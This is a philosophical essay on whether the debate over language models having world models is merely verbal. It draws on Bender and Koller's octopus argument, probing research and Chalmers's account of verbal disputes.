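# Is the dispute over whether language models have world models merely verbal?

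## The quarrel over language models and the words it uses

Large language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers disagree about what these models have inside them. Some hold that they only recombine the text they were trained on, a view usually called "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability). Others hold that they build a "world model", loosely, something inside the system that represents the state or workings of whatever the text describes. The argument goes back to at least 2020. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) still find the field starkly polarized, and they warn that people who use words such as "understanding" in different ways risk talking past one another.

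### The debate at the museum

On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, held *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) before an audience. The speakers were Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who had helped coin the parrot label, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper on the "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in language models. The moderator, Eliza Strickland of *IEEE Spectrum*, asked whether these models really understand or only mimic their training data.

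Bender said that language models do not understand. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports her argument that people using language draw on much more than the words, including context and cues from the speaker, while a language model has only the form of the words to learn from. She argued that a chatbot's reply makes sense because the reader makes sense of it. She called the claim that models understand extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence based on open data. She said that giving a system text and looking at the text it returns actually tests how closely it models its training data.

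Bubeck argued for yes, but he opened by saying that "Understanding is in the eye of the beholder", as the Computer History Museum's account quotes him. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions in AI research, had recorded fast progress, from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. Yet he didn't think benchmarks show understanding. He thought someone has to talk to the system and press it to see how deep it can go. He also proposed asking instead whether the chatbot helped *you* to understand something. By the end he was calling language models both parrot and spark, and describing understanding as a continuum.

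Bubeck can't have meant his remark about the beholder quite literally, since he went on to say how one should find out whether a model understands. Taken literally, it would end the debate, because two beholders could give opposite answers and both be right. Even on a looser reading, it is hard to find a statement that one speaker asserted and the other denied. If a chatbot handled every follow-up question an expert could devise, it would pass Bubeck's test for understanding, but Bender could accept every transcript and reply that the expert supplied the meaning. When they discussed benchmarks, she pointed out that these cover only a selection of cases, and he partly agreed. Both also disliked the term "artificial intelligence". She prefers "automation", and he thinks the systems are intelligent in a different way from people.

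One part of the exchange does look like a disagreement about fact. If a chatbot's answers reflect only its closeness to the training data, they should get worse as the questions move away from that data. This can be tested, though the test requires a little technical setup.

### What a language model is, and how researchers look inside one

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Engineers first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be".

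Training runs the network on existing text and adjusts its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the correct token is "be" and the network gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text.

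*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses "language model" for systems "trained on string prediction tasks". Companies that make chatbots then train these systems further, on sample conversations and on human rankings of their replies, so the term covers two slightly different things. "Next-token prediction" also describes only what training rewards. It doesn't specify what a network learns to compute in order to predict well. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. Good prediction doesn't prove that the network computes anything richer, either, so one has to examine the network itself.

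Looking inside a network means examining its **activations**, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations differ from sentence to sentence. Millière and Buckner discuss the words "The keys to the cabinet" as a test of grammar. The next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", although the nearer noun is singular. When a large network processes "cabinet", it computes thousands of numbers for that position at each layer. Do those numbers carry the information that the subject is plural?

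A **probe** is a simple function that researchers train to read such a fact off the activations. They collect many sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, and record the activations a₁, …, aₙ just before each verb. Then they fit weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b so that

w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b

comes out positive for plurals and negative for singulars. The test is whether the formula also sorts sentences that played no part in the fitting. If it does, the information is there. The function has to be simple, because an elaborate one might work out the answer for itself from scraps. And even a good probe establishes only a correlation: a network could carry the information and make no use of it.

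Researchers therefore use an **intervention**, in which they deliberately change a network's activations and see whether its output changes as they predicted. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which Millière and Buckner count as strong evidence that it had been relying on that information.

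The **training distribution** is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. "Match the verb to the nearest noun" works for sentences like "The keys are here" but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the nearest noun is "cabinet". Researchers call a local rule of this kind a heuristic. They can test whether a model has learned the heuristic or the real rule by controlling the text it is trained on. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject and verb are side by side, and the models still got the agreement right when many words came between them.

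In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an image classifier for skin lesions that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. That shortcut doesn't work where doctors use rulers differently. The more careful sceptics about language models, as Millière and Buckner describe them, similarly claim that the models largely succeed on cases close to their training data and fail to generalize reliably beyond them.

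Grammar is a convenient example. Researchers use the same tools in the dispute about world models, but they try to read or alter different facts in the model, such as where a city is or what is on a square of a game board.

### Six years of argument

The sceptics published their arguments before the experiments appeared. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. The parrots paper followed in March 2021. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello and reported that a representation of the board had formed inside it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations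 of Llama-2, a family of full-sized language models.

Mitchell reports a 2022 survey that asked specialists in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The respondents split almost evenly, but they may have taken "non-trivial" to mean different things.

By 2025 the wording had become a research topic. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three members of the Othello team, proposed a formal definition. They write that they had seen "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about". The museum debate took place the same year. In May 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) returned to the phrase she and her coauthors had introduced, after five years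 of watching how other people used it on social media.

### What people call a world model

The museum's account of the debate is all about understanding and never uses the term "world model". That term appeals because it seems more tractable. Mitchell concedes that "understanding" is ill-defined, but identifies mental world models as one thing that seems key to it in humans. The idea has a history in psychology, where Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In a talk called *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, asks whether networks that learn to generate text build representations of its meaning, and maybe even of the world it describes. But "world model" has several meanings too, which makes his question harder to settle by experiment than it sounds.

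Gurnee and Tegmark took the question of whether language models have world models as literally as possible and tried to extract "an actual map of the world", a set of places with their coordinates. They add that such a map is not yet a "dynamic causal world model". Mitchell collects other authors' definitions, which are more demanding. One requires "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world", and another requires representations that "preserve the causal structure of the environment" as far as the system's tasks make that necessary.

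Andreas has arranged these meanings on a scale, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. At the bottom is a look-up table, a stored list of answers to a fixed set of questions. One step up, a printed map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun had five per cent more mass. That takes a simulator, which computes with the forces themselves. Mitchell points out that all of these are tools for a user, and nobody understands very well what plays the part of the user when the model is inside a brain or a network.

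Whether a network has a world model can depend on which meaning one picks. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues requires only that the network represent the current state of its world in some nontrivial way, not that it be able to simulate the results of actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards, a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A network that faithfully represents the present position on a board but cannot project it one move ahead could have a world model by the first definition but not by the second, and no further experiment on that network would change either result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a network trained to predict text "is learning a world model", while critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attribute its success to "approximate retrieval"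 from memorized data. It therefore matters which meaning on the scale Sutskever is asserting and which his critics are denying.

Suppose both sides agreed on the result of every experiment, including what probes can decode, what interventions change, and where performance breaks down. Would anything be left to argue about?

Li and colleagues mention a toy case where the only disagreement left is about a word. A programmer could write a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It is clear how the program works and what it will do. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, but anyone who defines a world model purely by correct behaviour has to say that it does. Language models are much less transparent, and Li and colleagues observe that people often want to know whether their good performance has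 any chance of carrying over to cases unlike the ones in the test. Two researchers can accept every result so far and still expect different results from the next experiment, and then they disagree about a fact. Bender's objection at the museum is harder to classify. It concerns what understanding requires, so it might remain even after every experiment had been done, and it isn't obvious that this would make it an objection about a word.

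## How to tell a merely verbal dispute from a real one

Philosophers often accuse one another of arguing about words, and their usual example comes from William James. In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), he describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find everyone arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other side. The man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split over whether he also goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James to give it a majority.

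James told them that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, and then north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly turned towards him the whole time. Most of the campers thought this settled the dispute. One or two of the more heated ones called it an evasion and said they had meant "just plain honest English 'round'", a complaint that is better than it sounds and that philosophers still make.

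James drew a general test from the story. A dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference which side was right. But a dispute can be idle without being about words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives the example of two people arguing over whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits. The answer normally makes no practical difference, but they do disagree about pi, and agreeing on what "digit" means wouldn't help them.

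### What makes a dispute verbal

In Chalmers's account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. That disagreement has to explain the dispute in the right way. If two people argued over the meaning of a word and then contradicted each other about everything else out of spite, their later disputes wouldn't be verbal. A verbal dispute is merely verbal if nothing important to the subject depends on how people use the expression.

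A rough check for a verbal dispute is whether the parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed on what the word means. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of slides for a talk, Chalmers compares two cases. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is a planet, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree on whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

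A dispute can be merely verbal even if neither party can define the disputed word. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, but says it differs from other fish in having lungs and warm blood. Linnaeus classified whales with the mammals. The two could agree on every fact about the animal and differ only on whether to group it by its outward form or its biology, though neither may be able to define "fish".

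The parties to a verbal dispute often express different propositions, meaning that their sentences make different claims. One camper asserts that the man passes through all the points of the compass, the other denies that he passes along all the squirrel's sides, and each would accept the other's claim if he understood it. Defining verbal disputes this way would be simpler, but it would leave out disputes in which someone uses a word with the meaning it has in their community and is mistaken about what that meaning is. Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, has an example that Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes in full. An American says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native speaker of German who also speaks English, replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks "billion" means a million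 million, as *Billion* does in German. Since he intends to speak ordinary English, his "billion" still means a thousand million, and he has denied the proposition that the American asserted. By the simpler definition, they have a real disagreement about the world's population, but the disagreement would vanish if they wrote the number out in digits. Knoll lists four philosophers who would treat the "billion" dispute as a paradigm of a merely verbal one.

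Chalmers makes the same point by altering the squirrel story. Suppose both campers use "go round" to mean whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and English speakers mean only one thing. Then one camper is right and the other wrong about a single proposition, yet their argument is just as pointless as before. Chalmers calls a dispute narrowly verbal if it fits the simple account, and broadly verbal if it fits his own. In the later book version of *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he offers to call the contested cases "schmerbal disputes" if anyone objects to calling them verbal.

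Chalmers's definition assumes that speakers have at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean. Cohnitz doubts this, because young children use words competently before they can make judgements about words. It may also be that the campers disagree about the meaning of "go round" because they disagree about whether cases like this one count, rather than the reverse. Chalmers admits that he doesn't know whether that is correct. I don't think the answer matters much to the method he recommends, since the rough check works whichever disagreement explains the other.

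### The method of elimination

People often can't say what they mean by a word, and it can take real research to find out what a community means by it. Chalmers therefore proposes a method that doesn't depend on analysing meanings:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any words that both parties accept as its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
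3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by, and the parties can argue about that instead. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words for the subject.

If it isn't clear whether the new dispute is verbal, the parties ban another word and go through the steps again.

A disagreement is "part of" the original dispute, roughly, if settling it either way would also settle the original. Chalmers excludes disagreements that would do this only by determining how to use the disputed word. Suppose two astronomers give up the word "planet" and discover that they disagree about whether to respect tradition. Settling that might settle their quarrel about Pluto, but only by determining how they should use "planet". Chalmers doesn't offer the method as a mechanical procedure. Anyone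 who uses it must already be able to recognize clear cases of verbal and non-verbal disputes, which then help in judging unclear ones.

Questions of the form "What is X?" have a version of their own, the subscript gambit. Chalmers works it on free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A compatibilist says that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and an incompatibilist says that they couldn't. Suppose the compatibilist takes freedom to be the ability to do what one wants, while the incompatibilist takes it to be the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They give up the word "freedom" and use two new ones:

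- freedom₁ = the ability to do what one wants
- freedom₂ = the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices

The compatibilist and the incompatibilist may well agree that determinism leaves room for freedom₁ and rules out freedom₂. But perhaps the incompatibilist thinks that nobody is morally responsible for anything without freedom₂, and the compatibilist thinks that freedom₁ is enough. Then their dispute was real all along, and they can now state it more clearly, though they may want to apply the method again to "morally responsible".

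But they may find they also agree about responsibility. Both might hold that determinism allows a modest degree of it, but not the higher degree that would justify punishing people because they deserve it. They might also agree that freedom₂ would be very valuable to have and that freedom₁ is worth something. In that case they were only arguing about how much responsibility "free will" implies.

Chalmers thinks the dispute over free will may be real between some philosophers and verbal between others. P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may really disagree about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about it and differ only over the words "free will". So whether the free will debate is verbal depends on who is debating. The same is true of the squirrel dispute. If two campers agreed that the man went round some animal, but one of them thought it was a mouse,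 they could have a real dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel", because they would disagree about what kind of animal it was.

A dispute can also be partly verbal. Two people may understand the same sentence as different claims and also disagree about whether one of those claims is true. Clarifying what the sentence means then resolves only part of the dispute. Chalmers suspects that the literature on nearly every "What is X?" question in philosophy is partly verbal in this way. Different meanings can also hide a disagreement, when two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently.

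### Verbal disputes that matter

Two people might agree on every detail of how an interrogator treated a prisoner and disagree only on whether to call it torture. A philosopher could distinguish two senses of the word, torture₁ and torture₂, and show that they disagree about nothing else. But as Chalmers points out, whether a community counts an act as torture may seriously affect people's attitudes, and distinguishing the two senses won't change that effect.

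When a law or contract uses a word, its meaning can have practical consequences. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer who has paid a man five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two may disagree only about what counts as an argument, but they have to settle that to know whether the customer got what he paid for. Chalmers classes disputes like these as verbal but not merely verbal. The parties can't set the word aside, and they may bargain over how everyone should use it.

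### When the vocabulary runs out

If a language's only descriptive word were "tall" and its speakers banned it, they couldn't state a disagreement about who is tall, but they might still have one. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks it also happens in English with the most basic concepts.

A Kantian judges acts by whether they conform to certain duties, and a consequentialist judges them by their results. If they ban the word "right" and use right₁ for the Kantian's sense and right₂ for the consequentialist's, they still disagree about whether people ought to do what is right₁. "Ought" is so close to "right" that this hardly clarifies the dispute, so they ban it too, and then the other moral words. By the end they agree on every fact they can state about the act and its effects, and they have no words left in which to disagree. Chalmers concludes that they have reached bedrock,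 a substantive dispute, not one about the word "right", over a concept so basic that no more basic terms could make the dispute clearer. He treats the question of whether mice are conscious in the same way. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse.

This exception could make the method useless, because anyone who failed to state a remaining disagreement could claim to have reached bedrock. Chalmers replies that the claim is rarely plausible. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without the word "car", and still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word. He thinks the same of "semantic" and "physicalism", the doctrine that everything is physical.

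Chalmers has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock, and a philosopher's answer tends to follow from their other commitments. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and think about its own states, any further question about consciousness is empty. Chalmers believes a further question remains, so the two would disagree about whether an argument over the mouse was verbal. Chalmers's candidates for bedrock include consciousness, some uses of "ought", some notions of logic and, "just possibly", explanation. He expects other philosophers to add to the list, perhaps with intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs.

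### "But which one is really freedom?"

The compatibilist and the incompatibilist might agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂ and still protest that they disagree about which of the two is freedom. James's heated campers made the same protest about "round".

Chalmers can't see what this last disagreement could be about, except language or psychology. The parties may disagree about whether freedom₁ or freedom₂ better fits the way English speakers use "freedom", or about which one people have in mind when they think about freedom. Linguists and psychologists can investigate both questions, and the answers might even provide some evidence about what people value. But if the parties already agree on how valuable each is and what it makes possible, it is hard to see what else they could learn about freedom from a fact about the word.

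Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson pressed Chalmers on this. "Is physicalism the same thing as physicalism₁?" doesn't mention any word, so it looks like an ordinary question about the world, and ordinary questions are worth getting right. Chalmers replies with an example in which someone offers money for the correct answer to whether the man goes round the squirrel. The answer now matters, but people who know how the man and the squirrel moved can win the money by finding out how English speakers use "go round". A dispute about the exact position of a particle is different. Normally nobody would care about it, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the answer, studying usage wouldn't help anyone find it. Chalmers says that it would be "fetishistic" to value the remaining truth about going round for its own sake.

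The prize does show how the leftover question differs from one about a particle. The charge of fetishism is weaker, because it is a judgement about which truths are worth having, and Chalmers concedes that he can't settle whether such judgements are objective. His reply also assumes that the parties really have agreed about everything else, which is a strong assumption. Someone who insists that only freedom₂ is real freedom probably believes something more, such as that blame makes no sense without it. If so, the method requires that person to state the belief, and the parties can then argue about it.

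### Other tests and other verdicts

Chalmers's account has several rivals. *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (Vermeulen 2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some cases that could arise in philosophy.

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, counts a dispute as verbal when each side would be speaking the truth in the language of an imagined community that talks as that side does. His example is someone he knows who says that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, though everyone else he has asked says that it isn't. If a community were just like the English-speaking one except that everybody talked about cups as she does, an interpreter who gave their word "cup" its English meaning would have to suppose that they all keep making the same inexplicable mistake. It is more charitable,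 and more plausible, to take their "cup" to cover drinking glasses, which makes what they say true.

This doesn't make every dispute verbal. Another of Hirsch's friends claims that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community of people who believed this would take the claim back after a few experiments, so an interpreter should conclude that they are wrong about physics. Hirsch thinks most disputes are like this one, including those about God and extraterrestrial life.

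Hirsch and Chalmers differ over a case about lying. Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person says that she didn't lie. Another says that she did, because he mistakenly believes that "lie" covers any false statement, but he would change his mind if he reflected on his own concept of lying. Neither person defers to a community about what "lie" means, so imagining communities for them doesn't change what they mean by it. Chalmers therefore thinks the dispute is not verbal by Hirsch's test. He himself counts it as verbal, because the two people agree on everything Sue did.

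Hirsch and Chalmers differ more seriously about existence. Some philosophers hold that any two objects make up a third, and others deny it. Hirsch concludes that each side would speak the truth in its own community, and that the dispute is therefore merely verbal. Chalmers objects that if existence is a bedrock concept, the two communities could share it and one of them could be wrong. An interpreter who assumes that both are speaking the truth would then misunderstand at least one of them.

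Cohnitz quotes another definition, from Jenkins's *Merely Verbal Disputes* (2014). A dispute is merely verbal if the parties sincerely engage in what looks like a dispute, don't disagree about its subject matter, and appear to disagree only because they use some piece of language differently. The sincerity condition rules out two actors who argue on stage but agree in private. Cohnitz thinks Chalmers's rough check would wrongly count them as having a verbal dispute. Jenkins also doesn't require the parties to be able to resolve the dispute once they notice the difference in their language.

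That last point matters in a case that Cohnitz adapts from Chalmers. Two apples lie on an otherwise bare table. Humans say that there are two objects on the table, and Martians say that there are three, because they count the pair as an object too. They could end the dispute by agreeing that there are two objects by the human way of counting (h-objects) and three by the Martian way (m-objects). But suppose the human still insists that there really are no m-objects, and the Martian insists that there is more than the two h-objects. Suppose also that they have different basic concepts of existence, and neither can acquire the other's.

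This dispute is substantive by Chalmers's method, as Cohnitz applies it, because the parties still disagree and have no simpler terms in which to state their disagreement. It is verbal by Hirsch's test, because each community speaks the truth in its own language. It could also be merely verbal by Jenkins's definition, if the human and the Martian don't really disagree about what is on the table. Cohnitz calls it a deep conceptual disagreement. The two are talking past each other, but they can't discover this by drawing any distinction available to them. He reserves "merely verbal" for shallow cases, in which the dispute would disappear once rational parties separated meanings they can all grasp.

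Cohnitz objects that Chalmers is too lenient with philosophers, who can nearly always claim to have reached bedrock because they typically argue about fundamental matters in fundamental terms. But Cohnitz admits that his own definitions don't establish which actual disputes are deep conceptual disagreements, and that this would take independent evidence. If two people give up a word and can't state any remaining disagreement, but both insist that there is one, they can't use the method of elimination to tell whether they were arguing about the word, have reached bedrock, or have concepts that neither can explain to the other.

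## The case that language models recombine text without a model of the world

Applying the method of elimination to language models requires knowing what each side claims, and the sceptics don't all claim the same thing. Emily Bender argues mostly from principle that a system that learns only from text lacks something it needs for understanding, however well it performs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from performance that these systems make mistakes a system with a proper model of the world wouldn't make. Evidence that language models had stopped making those mistakes would weaken Marcus's argument but might not affect Bender's.

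### The argument from form

Bender and Koller start with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects a form to something outside language. People speak for a purpose, perhaps to get a window opened or to find out when Malala Yousafzai was born, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. They write the meaning relation as

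M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

An expression e also has a conventional meaning, s, which stays the same across contexts, and a second relation, C, pairs each e with its s. A listener who knows the language knows s, but still has to work out the speaker's intent, i, from s and what they know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realize that this means to pose with a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of conventional meaning, and assume only that it connects language to something outside language, for instance by letting people test whether a sentence is true against a model of the world.

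The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model receives only form in its training.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a system to learn M or C.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The opening premise is a working definition of meaning, which Bender and Koller admit is "notoriously hard" to define. The premise about training is true by definition, since they use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that form doesn't carry enough information.

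They support that claim partly with research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Infants raised with English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about learning from text, because the children didn't learn even when television gave them pictures along with the words.

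Bender and Koller also imagine training a model only on the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to execute a program. The model has never been shown what a program does when it runs. They call this test ridiculous and say that is their point, because the text of a program doesn't include information on how to execute it.

Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks stating what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these. But they say its developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and it would then have partial grounding in addition to form. This concedes a lot, because a unit test is itself text. If some strings carry information about what other strings do, then whether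 a text contains enough information to learn from depends on the particular text. An experiment could also settle whether a network needs its developers' help to use that information.

### The octopus

The best-known part of the 2020 paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

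O can keep up the conversation while A chats about her day, because this kind of talk is mainly social and his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but he answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote similar things. A may well be satisfied with this reply. When a bear chases A, she grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but O can't help her.

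Because O is brilliant and may listen for as long as he likes, his failure can't come from stupidity or too few messages. The story also explains why people are easily taken in. A assumes that whoever writes English means something by it, so she finds a meaning in O's reply and credits him with it. Bender and Koller predict that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words are about, and that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Bender still uses a simplified version of the story in the slides for her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender 2026), in which an intelligent learner has access only to form and so learns only patterns in form.

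Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Nobody would expect that answer from a chatbot in 2026. Whether the improvement counts against their argument depends on what the bear example was supposed to show. O certainly couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but A asked only for advice in words, and an eavesdropper who had heard enough talk about bears and sticks might be able to give good advice.

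Their reply is that people constantly think of new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This assumes that memorizing pairs is the only alternative to learning meaning. Researchers who believe in world models think there is another: a network might learn general facts about whatever the text describes, and use them to answer messages it has never seen. (Some philosophers answer the octopus differently, by arguing that a word can refer to coconuts through the community that uses it.)

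When Bender and Koller wrote their paper, researchers had started to build translation systems by training language models on separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

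One could treat any success this way, including a working catapult. The argument could still be right, because if understanding means connecting words to something outside language, a system might do everything with text that a person can and still not understand. But then the argument gives no reason to expect failures, which Bender and Koller did expect. A text-only system that passed every sensitive test would refute their prediction about behaviour but not their claim about meaning.

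They also grant that BERT, a language model from Google, has "probably learned something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. So finding that a probe can read some facts about the world from a network's activations doesn't by itself contradict their view.

### What the parrots passage denies

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues repeat the argument from form and say that experiments support it. They think language models take tests of understanding without any actual understanding, and that researchers can show this by removing misleading cues from the tests.

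The 2020 paper describes two such experiments. Niven and Kao (2019) modified a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT had done surprisingly well. They added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another. They suspected that BERT relied on whether the sentences shared words, a rule by which "The doctor phoned the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer phoned the doctor. BERT scored well below chance on questions designed so that such rules gave the wrong answer.

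This is ordinary evidence, and a later model could do better on the same questions. But Bender and colleagues also ask what anyone would learn from a model that could "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. They are right that a high score means little if the test contains giveaways. But if every high score must be cheating, test results can support the claim but never count against it.

The passage that made the parrot famous comes later, in a section on why people find machine text meaningful. Bender and colleagues write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", meaning that the reader supplies it. Bubeck said nearly the same about understanding at the museum four years later. They add that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing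 thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do that. Bender condenses the end of the passage on a slide, which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without any reference to meaning.

Bender denies that language models have communicative intent. When people in the AI industry reply that humans are stochastic parrots too, she answers that people reuse phrases they have heard because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate (WHYY, *Artificial voices sound like us*). It is hard to see how any transcript could count against her denial, since a person and a machine might produce the same sentence, and reading it wouldn't reveal whether anyone had meant it. Someone who wanted to show that a machine has intents would first have to say what an intent is, and then look for evidence beyond the text.

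The denial that language models have any model of the reader's mind is easier to challenge. The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence and finds this part the hardest to accept, because the AI industry now adjusts its systems to an imagined reader, partly by having people evaluate their replies. Researchers could also test the denial by training a probe for what the user seems to know, then intervening to see whether the chatbot explains more or less. If its explanations changed, most people would say that it had some model of its reader.

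The most relevant claim here is that language models lack "any model of the world", and the reason Bender and colleagues give barely supports it. A weather-forecasting computer has never shared a thought with a listener, yet it certainly has a model of the atmosphere. The claim must therefore rest on the argument from form, whose conclusion was about meaning, not world models.

It also depends on what "grounded" means. In Salvaggio's own interpretation, the sentence is about what the text rests on, not everything inside the system. He would accept the claim that the text rests on a model of the system's "own world", a picture that arises from how people write and differs from the actual state of things. He thinks that a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is more useful, but that it still only receives more text and responds with text.

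If Salvaggio is right, finding an accurate map inside a network would not contradict the passage, since the map might come entirely from the way people write about cities. But the passage could also mean that no representation of the world inside the network guides what it writes. Probes and interventions test that claim directly, and a successful intervention on such a map would count against it.

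### Description, metaphor or hypothesis

In her May 2026 post, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description or a metaphor, not an empirical hypothesis. She says the nearest thing to a hypothesis is the 2020 argument. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), a journal interview with her, had already treated the phrase as a metaphor and discussed its influence on how people talk about AI.

Her clarification is fair to the 2021 paper, which was mainly about the risks of large language models. A metaphor can be more or less apt, but no experiment can refute it. However, "without any reference to meaning" describes how a system works. Once people agree on what meaning is, that description is either true or false of a given system, even if nobody offered it as a hypothesis.

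Bender has also made claims that sound empirical. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. If she meant this statistically, it is false, because language models, unlike a Magic 8 ball, do better on easy questions than on hard ones and can be trained to score well on exams. She may have meant instead that nothing in the system aims at the truth, so a correct answer is a kind of luck even when it comes nearly every time. That is another claim about intent, and the number of correct answers can't confirm or refute it.

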